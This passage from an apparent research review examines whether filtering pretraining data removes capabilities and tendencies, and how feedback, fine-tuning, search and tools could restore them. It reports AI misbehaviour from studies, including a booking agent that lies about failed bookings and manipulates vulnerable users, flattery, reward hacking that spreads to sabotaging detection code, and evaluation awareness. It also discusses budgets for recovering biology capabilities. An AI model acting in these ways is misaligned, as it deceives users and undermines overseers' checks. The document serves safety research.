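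These results concern answers written by other models, so they don't show that filtering web text before pretraining fails in the same way. But developers often fine-tune new models on the answers of older ones, and a filtered model could pick up the unwanted tendency at that stage, before any user has rated its answers.

### What toxicity filters leave behind

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the usual practice of removing toxic text before pretraining. They trained models with about 1 billion weights on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They had the models continue 3,000 passages, some hostile to minorities, and used an automatic rating service to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

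| What the researchers did after pretraining | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Asked for respectful answers in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuned on preferences (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weakly steered the internal activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |

In the first row, the model trained on clean text was only eight points less toxic than the one trained on 4chan, probably because a model trained to continue text tends to match its tone. Some toxic text must also have remained in C4, though Li and colleagues regard the dataset as almost entirely clean.

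Preference fine-tuning then lowered toxicity by 22 points in the model trained on 4chan data and by less than 3 in the other. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on a lot of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without disturbing much else. As evidence, simple classifiers that read the models' activations were about one percentage point better, on average, at recognising toxic text in a model trained with 4chan data.

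If a distinct representation makes toxicity easier to reduce, as this explanation holds, it should also make toxicity easier to increase. The model trained on clean text might then be harder to shift with ratings that favour abuse, just as it was with ratings that discouraged it. Li and colleagues trained their models only towards less toxicity, so their results do not show that a filtered model is easy to make toxic again.

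In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied a different tendency, compliance with harmful requests. They scored web pages for safety and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of those pages. After the same kind of safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems and tested them again. The model pretrained on unfiltered text now complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model pretrained on only the safest pages complied with 43.8%.

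The maths problems contained no harmful requests, and nobody had rewarded the model for complying with such requests. The most likely explanation is that a chatbot learns to comply from every ordinary question it answers, and refusal is a fragile exception that unrelated training weakens. Filtering out harmful pages can't remove the habit of complying, because harmless pages and conversations also teach it.

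Adding text helped. When Maini and colleagues included rewritten versions of the unsafe pages that explained the dangers, compliance after the maths training fell to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral explanations lowered it to 20.0%.

O'Brien and colleagues retested two of Maini and colleagues' models, one filtered and one unfiltered. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and it was substantially more vulnerable than the unfiltered model when the prompt contained such examples. Circuit breaking protected the models much better than filtering did.

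Li et al. and Maini et al. suggested that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien et al. found that their own models were safer when trained without hazardous biology data, so they proposed that this need applies only to tendencies, which don't depend on precise facts.

The distinction is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. The biology models had four times as many weights as Maini and colleagues' models, and the researchers used different filters and tests. The filters for harmful text may also have let more of it through, in which case a better filter might work. Fine-tuning a model on examples of compliance also supplies the behaviour directly, which takes much less searching than finding it through scores.

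### Unwanted behaviour from ordinary feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed early on how strongly approval ratings can change a model's behavior. They had existing chat models, including a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, talk with simulated users who rated the conversations, then trained the models on those ratings. A model meant to help users book travel learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In other settings, models learned to encourage users' harmful choices.

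Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating the others properly. The researchers used a second model to remove manipulative conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler. No one had filtered manipulation out of these models' pretraining data, so the ratings may only have strengthened a tendency they already had.

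OpenAI had a similar experience with real users. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse poor ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

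OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for flattery. OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. The company has never said that it filtered flattery out of GPT-4o's pretraining data, and its remark about holding flattery in check suggests that the tendency was already present.

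Anthropic found that rewarding one kind of misbehaviour can produce others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program report that its tests have passed. They trained a pretrained model on documents describing such tricks, then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the tricks worked. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

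This experiment is even further from a test of filtering, because the researchers had added descriptions of the cheating to the model's training data instead of removing them. But it suggests one way filtering could help. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Whether cheating leads to wider misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on what the model associates with cheating. Those associations presumably come from the pretraining text, in which people who cheat are often dishonest in other ways too. A model pretrained on different text might learn to cheat without the wider misbehaviour.

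### Changing what a model reads about AI

The best evidence that pretraining text can shape a tendency comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers suspected that models misbehave partly because their training data contains so many stories and articles about AI systems that misbehave. To test this, they trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI by cutting about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

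The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers wrote the invented documents to match the scenarios based on articles, and held back those based on textbooks to check whether the effect carried over.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
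|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little (filtered) | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly helped here, unlike in the studies of toxicity and harmful requests. But a model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model had no strong tendency to misbehave for the filter to remove. Good examples helped far more than filtering, and combining the two worked about as well as good examples alone.

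Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on examples of good AI behaviour still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. So preference training doesn't simply erase what a model learned earlier. The model trained on examples of bad AI behaviour also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that bad examples can make later training more effective.

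None of this further training rewarded misaligned choices, though. The preference pairs were mostly about general helpfulness, and the safety examples among them covered misuse and toxicity. The tendency therefore survived training that wasn't designed to reverse it. The researchers did not try reinforcement learning. They also found that adding good examples in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely.

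The timing results also suggest that such tendencies may be easy to change. When the good examples were added only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after the further training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. Half a billion tokens at the end were nearly as effective as ten times that amount spread over the whole run, so later feedback in the opposite direction might also work quickly.

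### Hiding how training and testing work

Some researchers want to filter a narrower kind of text about AI. *The case for removing alignment and ml research* earlier proposed removing documents about how models work and how developers detect misaligned ones. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, November 2026) suggested filtering details of specific training environments, evaluations and oversight methods. Recent models sometimes reason about how their actions during training will affect their later behaviour. Cam mentions that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 has reasoned in detail about how GRPO strengthens different behaviours. A model that knows less about these details may find it harder to behave well only when its behaviour affects training. Cam describes the case as mostly conceptual, with experiments under way.

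A filtered model could work out a missing detail from its rewards only if that detail affects the score. Suppose a monitor reads the model's written reasoning and lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. Training will favour reasoning that leaves cheating out, even if the model has never read about monitors. If the monitor only keeps records for staff to read, it doesn't affect the rewards, so the model can't learn about it from them. An evaluation's name and release date also stay hidden unless they appear in the tasks.

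A model that trains on thousands of artificial exercises may learn to recognise them. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research describes training a model against covert misbehaviour. His team first removed every training example in which the model showed awareness of being tested, but such awareness still increased during a fairly short training run. The model had presumably read about AI evaluations during pretraining, so the tasks may have elicited this awareness rather than taught it.

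A model can also learn what earns a reward without becoming inclined to pursue it. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for models that try to please whatever grades them instead of doing the intended task. They took versions of a model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, and used invented documents to teach each version what the grader liked and what others, such as users, liked. Then they checked whether versions with more reinforcement learning were more inclined to please the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such increase, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this motive.

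### Filtered and unfiltered twins under the same ratings

To test whether ratings can rebuild a filtered tendency, researchers would need to pretrain two models from scratch that differ only in the filter, one on ordinary text and one on text without, for example, flattery. They would then give both the same basic chatbot training. People should write the examples for this training, since answers from another model could bring the tendency back unnoticed.

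Next, each twin would answer the same questions several times, and raters would choose among its answers. The raters must never write or edit an answer, because they would then be supplying the behaviour. Simulated raters with a known, mild preference for flattery would make the experiment repeatable, while human raters would make it realistic. Another pair of twins should receive random ratings, to show how much training alone changes the amount of flattery.

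The main result would be the number of ratings each twin needs before, say, half its answers to questions on new subjects are flattering. The researchers should first sample both twins thousands of times, because if the filtered twin already flatters in 4% of answers, the filter missed some flattery and the ratings have less to rebuild. They should also repeat the whole experiment with different random starting weights. That would take a lot of computing time, since each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip.

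Raters might reward flattery only because it comes with something else they like, such as a warmer tone. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help separate the effect of rewarding flattery from that of rewarding what comes with it. Reversing the ratings afterwards would test the other half of Li and colleagues' explanation. If they are right, the unfiltered twin should lose its flattery faster.

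The researchers could test O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis directly by removing both flattery and medicine from the filtered twin's data. If the same number of ratings restored flattery but not medical knowledge, the contrast would no longer depend on comparing different models and filters.

A cheaper version is possible now because Tice and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models. Anyone with a moderate budget could rate both for a tendency such as resisting shutdown in simulated scenarios. Even a clear advantage for the filtered model might not matter much in practice. If it took 800 ratings to make an unfiltered model flatter users and 8,000 to make a filtered one do so, users of a popular chatbot could supply either number within a day.

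## Search with documents and tools

When a feedback loop lets a model open documents, browse the web or run experiments, the model can read content missing from its training data before it answers. Feedback then only has to teach the model to find and use that content. A physician's verdict on an answer carries at most one bit of information, while the 250-word abstract of a medical paper carries more than 600 bits, assuming two new bits per token.

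A model that can search has much less to learn. Picking out one document from a million takes about 20 bits of information, and a search engine supplies most of them if the query is sensible. Search skills also carry over between questions, and filtering out medical data leaves them mostly intact. The filtered model may not know the right technical terms for its first query, but the first page it opens will often contain them.

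A model doesn't retain the content of its context. Unless someone trains it on a document, it needs that document again for the next question.

### Why perfect removal doesn't prevent this

Researchers at Google DeepMind made the general argument before anyone had tested it on filtered models. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, distinguish basic facts from the concepts that a model can build out of them. In their example, a developer wants a model that can't reason about tigers. The model knows that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. A user can therefore define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. In symbols,

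M′(context + x) ≈ M(x)

where M is the original model, M′ is the model after removal, and x is a question about tigers.

The argument applies equally to a model that never read about tigers, so better filtering of the training data doesn't answer it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to screen what users ask and what the model replies. They expect screening to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on context. A refusal can help a malicious user by revealing which recipes are worth pursuing. Developers can enforce screening only on closed models, since anyone who runs published weights can leave it out.

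The paper has no experiments. Tigers are also an easy case, because the definition is three words long and uses only concepts the model still has. For arbitrary facts, such as a drug's brand name, the context has to contain the fact itself. Someone who types in a definition must already know it, but a search tool removes that requirement.

### An exam with the answers in the prompt

The most direct evidence on filtered models is the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on its 1,000 questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included the source abstract. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions, which experts were meant to be able to answer from memory and other people were meant to find hard without the abstract and trivial with it.

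Since the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, this result mainly shows that filtering left the models' reading comprehension intact. It doesn't show that they could combine ten papers into a plan.

Filtering alone didn't stop models from answering correctly when the answer was in the prompt, but adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, made them resist doing so. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood retraining followed by open-book questions. This is probably because retraining quickly undoes circuit breaking, as it did in their other tests, and the abstract then supplies the information that the filter removed.

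### Looking up a fact and learning a skill

*CLBench-V* (2026), a benchmark with text and images, separates three levels of using a document: finding information in it, applying new information, and learning new knowledge from it. The open-book biology questions mostly test the first level.

Models have done much worse on harder tasks. *CL-bench* (2026) has 1,899 tasks that require a model to learn from the provided material and apply what it learned. The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Much stronger models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now. The 23.7% figure may also understate GPT-5.1's ability, because each task has about 17 checks. If an answer must pass every check, a model that passes each one 92% of the time will solve only about a quarter of the tasks.

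A feedback loop can help a model use a document more effectively. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a loop in which one AI agent challenges another over an unfamiliar text, and both keep written notes. The challenged agent's notes then go into the prompt for the real tasks. The loop uses no outside feedback and doesn't change the weights. A filtered medical model might use a method like this to turn a textbook chapter into working notes without a physician's help.

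An experiment with a model trained on old text shows how hard it can be to learn a skill from context. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights, trained on text from before 1931. It is in effect a filtered model whose target domain includes digital computers. The researchers put a few Python functions in the prompt and gave talkie and smaller models of the same kind 100 attempts at each problem in a programming test.

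These models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the modern web, although they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a simple one-liner or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

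A handful of examples is much less helpful than a manual. Zhao and colleagues restored all 20 algorithms by giving their unlearned model step-by-step explanations, but that model already knew how to program. The old text also put talkie at a disadvantage. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions of old books as from human ones, and 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. Even so, talkie's results suggest that a page of text can restore a fact much more easily than a whole skill.

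### Tools that return new information

Some tools return information that no document contains, such as a program's output or the result of a blood test. These results enter the context just as a web page does, and they usually contain more information than a score. For example, a model that has never seen a sorting algorithm can learn from a failed test only that its program is wrong, but it can see from the program's output which numbers are out of place.

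OpenAI has begun to measure how well a model predicts experimental results, which affects how many experiments a search would need. Its GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in Turner (2026), *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI built the test from 21 unpublished results by seven academics. Giving a test like this to a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one would show how much filtering impairs the choice of experiments, though 21 results are too few to detect a small difference.

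### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI combined reinforcement learning with web browsing to find out how dangerous its open model gpt-oss could become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and to use a browser when answering biology questions. They trained another version to solve cybersecurity challenges.

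They compared the results with the original gpt-oss, three open models from other developers, and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

Training substantially raised the model's scores on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, it roughly matched o3 on average. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b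 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers agreed that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level.

The browser was much more useful in biology than in cybersecurity. On cybersecurity challenges, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. The researchers had blocked websites that contained solutions, which must be part of the reason browsing helped so rarely. But most of the failures they saw came from problems that browsing can't fix, such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

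The study provides little evidence about data filtering, because gpt-oss was not missing much biology knowledge for the browser to restore. Despite its reduced biology data, it did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model with similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that training the model on the documents their filter had removed might have raised its scores further.

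The comparison with o3 is now mainly historical. In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored above every human expert on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests. The closest recent counterpart to the gpt-oss study is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards. SecureBio found the model highly capable, but not a clear step up from earlier ones. However, GPT-6.2 Astra is a closed model, and SecureBio did not test how far malicious fine-tuning could push it. No developer seems to have published a worst-case study like OpenAI's for a newer open model.

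### Could a person just read the documents?

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could look up the information directly, so a filtered model probably adds little. This argument is convincing for their test, where anyone could answer the questions after reading the abstract. It is less convincing if the person doesn't know which paper to look for, can't understand it, or can't apply it to their problem.

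*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who also had AI models. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on some of them. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. So AI models helped novices more than internet access alone, at least on written problems.

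However, these models were not filtered for the study, so they could answer from memory as well as from documents. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that much of the advantage came from the models' own knowledge and reasoning. A filtered model would lack much of that knowledge. For one long task, the researchers gave the novices the key published paper, which they think probably reduced the benefit of having a model. Models therefore seem to help partly by finding the right source.

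The advantage was much smaller in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt virology-related laboratory tasks over eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

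The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have detected only a very large difference. The group with AI models had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, so the models probably helped somewhat. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues also found that the models often suggested incorrect materials. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones might help more.

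Researchers could isolate what a filtered model adds by giving novices a medical library and written patient cases. Some would work with the library alone, some would also have a filtered model, and others would have the library and an unfiltered model. If novices did better with the filtered model than with the library alone, the difference would measure how much the model helped by selecting, explaining and applying documents. Any further improvement with the unfiltered model would come from the medicine it learned in pretraining. That knowledge might matter most when a document is wrong, because a filtered model has less to check it against. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

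### Giving the documents to trusted users

Developers could also benefit from a filtered model's ability to use documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could connect it to a database of the removed knowledge for trusted users only. For example, a vaccine researcher and an anonymous customer would use the same filtered model, but it could access the database only when responding to the researcher.

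At present, providers usually change the restrictions instead. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI offered vetted security workers a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) points out that giving users different filter settings leaves the model's underlying capability intact. If the sensitive material were filtered out of the training data and kept in a separate database, a jailbreak would expose much less.

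This works only if users can't prompt the model into opening the database. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) proposes switching private parts of a model on and off for each user, and assumes that attackers will falsely claim in their prompts to be authorised. In this design, a separate identity system grants permission, and the private parts stay off if the permission is missing or malformed. Document search and other tools need their own permission checks. The provider would also have to restrict ordinary web browsing, or anyone could retrieve any removed papers that are public.

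The provider can easily update a database or withdraw access to it at any time. But trusted users could copy the documents, and judging by talkie, reading them may not give a model the full skill. Roland and colleagues avoid the second problem by storing the knowledge in the weights. Training on virology text always updates a small virology module, but only sometimes updates the shared weights. The developer can then switch off the module for everyone except trusted users. One training run produced five versions of a model at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. However, the developer has to choose the restricted subjects before pretraining, whereas it could add a document to a database later.

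## What a safety case based on data filtering can claim

A developer who has filtered a subject out of a model's training data may cite that as a reason the model is safe to release. The formal way to argue this is a safety case, which the UK first introduced for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes four parts of a safety case: objectives, such as a maximum acceptable risk; arguments that the system meets them; evidence for the arguments; and a scope, which states the conditions under which they hold. A reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. Critics of a filtered model therefore don't have to restore the missing capability to win the argument.

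### Inability arguments and filtered models

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server. A control argument relies on safeguards around the model, such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the AI could cause harm but wouldn't, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that people have good reason to trust. Data filtering supports an inability argument. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups it with unlearning and distillation as ways to stop a model from having harmful knowledge or abilities.

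An inability argument starts with a red team, people who play the attackers. They list ways to cause harm with the model and design harmless "proxy tasks" that the model would have to be able to do for those plans to work. The developer must then show that the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the model had it. The developer must also argue that the model will stay incapable for as long as people use it, and that the red team is about as resourceful as real attackers.

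The fine-tuning step causes trouble for filtered models. It is meant to expose hidden abilities, but enough medical text will also teach a filtered model medicine, so no filter could pass if the model had to fail after any amount of fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues ask whether someone can "quickly" fine-tune the model to do the tasks, without saying how quickly. A safety case for a filtered model has to supply that number. The argument then comes down to three claims:

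1. Absence: at release, the model can't do the tasks in the target domain.
2. Recovery: no search within a stated budget restores the capability.
3. Uplift: whatever a search does restore adds little to what people can do without the model.

The uplift claim is a backup, because if it is true, the release adds little risk even when the filter fails. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that the absence and recovery claims both hold, and 70% sure that the uplift would be small if either failed. The chance that the argument fails is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) suggest attaching probabilities to claims in this way in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A disaster would also require someone with the intent and means to cause one. Still, 6% is far above the example threshold in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, which is a one in ten million chance per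 year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

### What supports each claim and what defeats it

Goemans and colleagues wrote their safety case template for cyberattacks, but its method also applies to data filtering. Each claim is listed with its evidence and its "defeaters", which are specific reasons the claim might be false despite that evidence.

The evidence for the absence claim is poor performance on exams, open questions and practical tasks. Best-of-n sampling is the natural feedback loop for testing the claim because it doesn't change the model, and a search for better prompts can follow. The claim fails if target text leaked through the filter or if the model can assemble answers from permitted subjects. A badly chosen test can hide either problem. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly on. With filtering,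 evaluators can also pick such tasks by accident. If the same list of medical terms shaped both the filter and the exam, the exam covers the material that the filter was best at removing. For example, a model that still knows a fair amount about heart attacks might fail every question about "myocardial infarction".

Evaluators test the recovery claim with feedback loops (evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and preference fine-tuning) and with plain retraining on the removed material. Some of these methods give stronger evidence than others when they fail. Clymer and colleagues consider training on worked examples the gold standard. If a model still can't do a task after that, it very probably can't do it, at least by the method in the examples. A failed reinforcement learning run shows less, because the method doesn't directly encourage intelligent exploration. The most serious defeater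 is an attacker with better data than the evaluator, such as Goemans and colleagues' example of a state with a private collection of software vulnerabilities. A better search method published after the release would also defeat the claim.

Researchers testing the uplift claim need to study a loop in which a person asks the model, judges the answers, looks things up and tries again. They compare people who have the model with people who don't. Goemans and colleagues want to know how well people at several skill levels do with web search alone, but caution that volunteers may lack the motives and constraints of real attackers. The comparison also depends on other companies, because a restored model adds little while equally capable unfiltered models are easy to get, but adds more if their developers later restrict access.

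The template's advice to test the easiest routes to harm, such as helping a non-expert, doesn't suit filtered models. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to be a concern on other routes. But a novice who only chats with a filtered model may get nothing from it, while an engineer could retrain it in an afternoon and then give it to the novice. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that such retraining has historically taken time and skill. A good coding agent could provide much of the skill and save much of the time.

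### Closed services and open weights

Which loops a developer has to consider depends on how people get access to the model.

| | Closed service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Possible within usage limits, and visible to the developer | Unlimited and private |
| Evolutionary search | Prompts only | Prompts, internal activations and weights |
| User ratings | Change the model only if the developer trains on them | Anyone can train on their own ratings |
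| Reinforcement learning, preference fine-tuning and retraining | Only through a fine-tuning interface, where the developer can screen the data | Unlimited |
| Documents and tools | The developer can restrict its own tools and screen what users paste in | The user decides |
| If a claim turns out to be false | The developer can restrict or withdraw the model | Nobody can recall the copies |

The safety case for a closed service combines an inability argument, based on filtering, with a control argument, based on usage limits and data screening. Clymer and colleagues note that control measures work only while the weights are secure. If someone steals the weights, the right-hand column applies. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that a company would always withdraw a product promptly, because a shutdown is costly.

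For open weights, the budget in the recovery claim has to match that of the most capable person who might share the result. Even if most users never retrain anything, a single group can restore the capability and post the weights for everyone else to use. The claim also has no natural end date, and Goemans and colleagues say that an open model needs a more future-proof analysis for this reason.

A fine-tuning interface falls in between. The developer can reject a file full of medical articles and can test each customer's model before switching it on. Reward-based fine-tuning is harder to screen, since the customer may upload no medical text, only questions and a scoring program.

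### How to state a budget

To be testable, a claim that data filtering is hard to undo should state a budget for recovering the capabilities, covering at least computing, data, the scorer's expertise and time. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly describes attackers as differing in their skill at elicitation, their computing power, and the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers.

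A developer might claim, for example, that nobody can restore the capability with 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, the target-domain text found in a week of web searching, 500 hours of a specialist's time, and any method that becomes public within a year of release. Operations are a better unit than dollars because computing gets cheaper. Maiwald and colleagues reported how many operations it took to restore their protein models, then converted that number to dollars at $4 per hour for a high-end chip. At their rates, 10²⁰ operations cost about $330.

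Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes two such allowances, one for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and one for additional training with more than 10% of the compute used in pretraining. Once the allowances run out, the developer has to write a new safety case.

The 10% allowance is only an illustration, but it sets a far stricter test than any in the filtering experiments. O'Brien and colleagues' longest retraining run used 305 million tokens, or 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. Ten per cent would be 55 billion tokens, about 180 times as many, and nobody knows how their filtered models would behave after that much retraining. The protein models recovered with less than half a per cent of their pretraining compute, well within the allowance.

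### The budget for a medical model

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model with about a billion weights whose training data was filtered to remove medical documents, like the largest one Glarou and Jaggi tested. Their model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart in predicting medical articles after further training on 100,000 tokens. At Maiwald and colleagues' rates, that training takes about two seconds on one chip. Answering medical questions well would surely take more text, but training on even the full 305 million tokens would take under two hours and cost about $6.

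Computing power is not the main obstacle to recovering filtered capabilities, and in medicine neither is text, because anyone can download thousands of open-access articles. The claim that medical capabilities are hard to recover therefore fails as soon as the weights are public. The same claim might hold longer for hazardous biology, where good text is harder to obtain.

Suppose the attacker has no articles and relies only on feedback from a physician, who grades the model's answers for three months. At one answer a minute, 500 hours of work yields 30,000 verdicts. At $100 an hour, the physician costs $50,000, while generating the answers costs perhaps a dollar, so scoring is now the bottleneck. If the model answers a particular question correctly once in 10,000 attempts, 30,000 attempts at it will produce a right answer 95% of the time. Verdicts used for training instead would carry at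 most 30,000 bits, about 15% of what the articles' 100,000 tokens would hold at two bits each.

The developer faces an awkward sum when testing for this. Since N failures in a row still allow a success rate of about 3/N, an attacker with n tries could have a chance of success of up to 3n/N. To keep that below 5%, the developer needs

3n/N ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ 60n

The developer has to sample and grade 60 times as many answers as the attacker could, or 1.8 million for this one question. A physician would need about 15 years to grade them. But the developer already knows the right answer, so a program or another model can compare each sample with it. The developer doesn't have this advantage on tasks without a reliable answer key.

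The attacker may also find a cheaper scorer. A bank of old exam questions with answers could replace the physician for reinforcement learning, and 1.6 million practice answers from a model this small would probably cost less than $100 to generate and train on. The limit on the search is then how often the model gets any of those questions right before training.

Another AI model could also do the grading. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting in chemistry and biology, so a budget based on physicians' hours overstates how scarce expert judgement is. However, anyone with access to an unfiltered model that can grade medical answers could ask it for medical advice directly. Access to such a model therefore weakens the recovery claim but strengthens the uplift claim. The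 exception is a model that will grade answers but refuses to write them. A developer should check for this, because refusal training often covers requests for instructions but may not cover requests to assess someone else's.

### How to test the claims

In its protocol for finding out the most a model can do, the AI Security Institute asks researchers to set a suitable baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the training data, fix obvious failures in the set-up, and report both positive and negative results. It suggests trying techniques such as best-of-n sampling, tools and groups of cooperating model instances, and cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Document filtering set Rathi and Radford's largest medical model back by a factor of about 30 in compute, so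 a developer who didn't try these techniques could badly overestimate a filter's effect. But the two figures come from different tasks, and the techniques may well help less when a model has little relevant knowledge.

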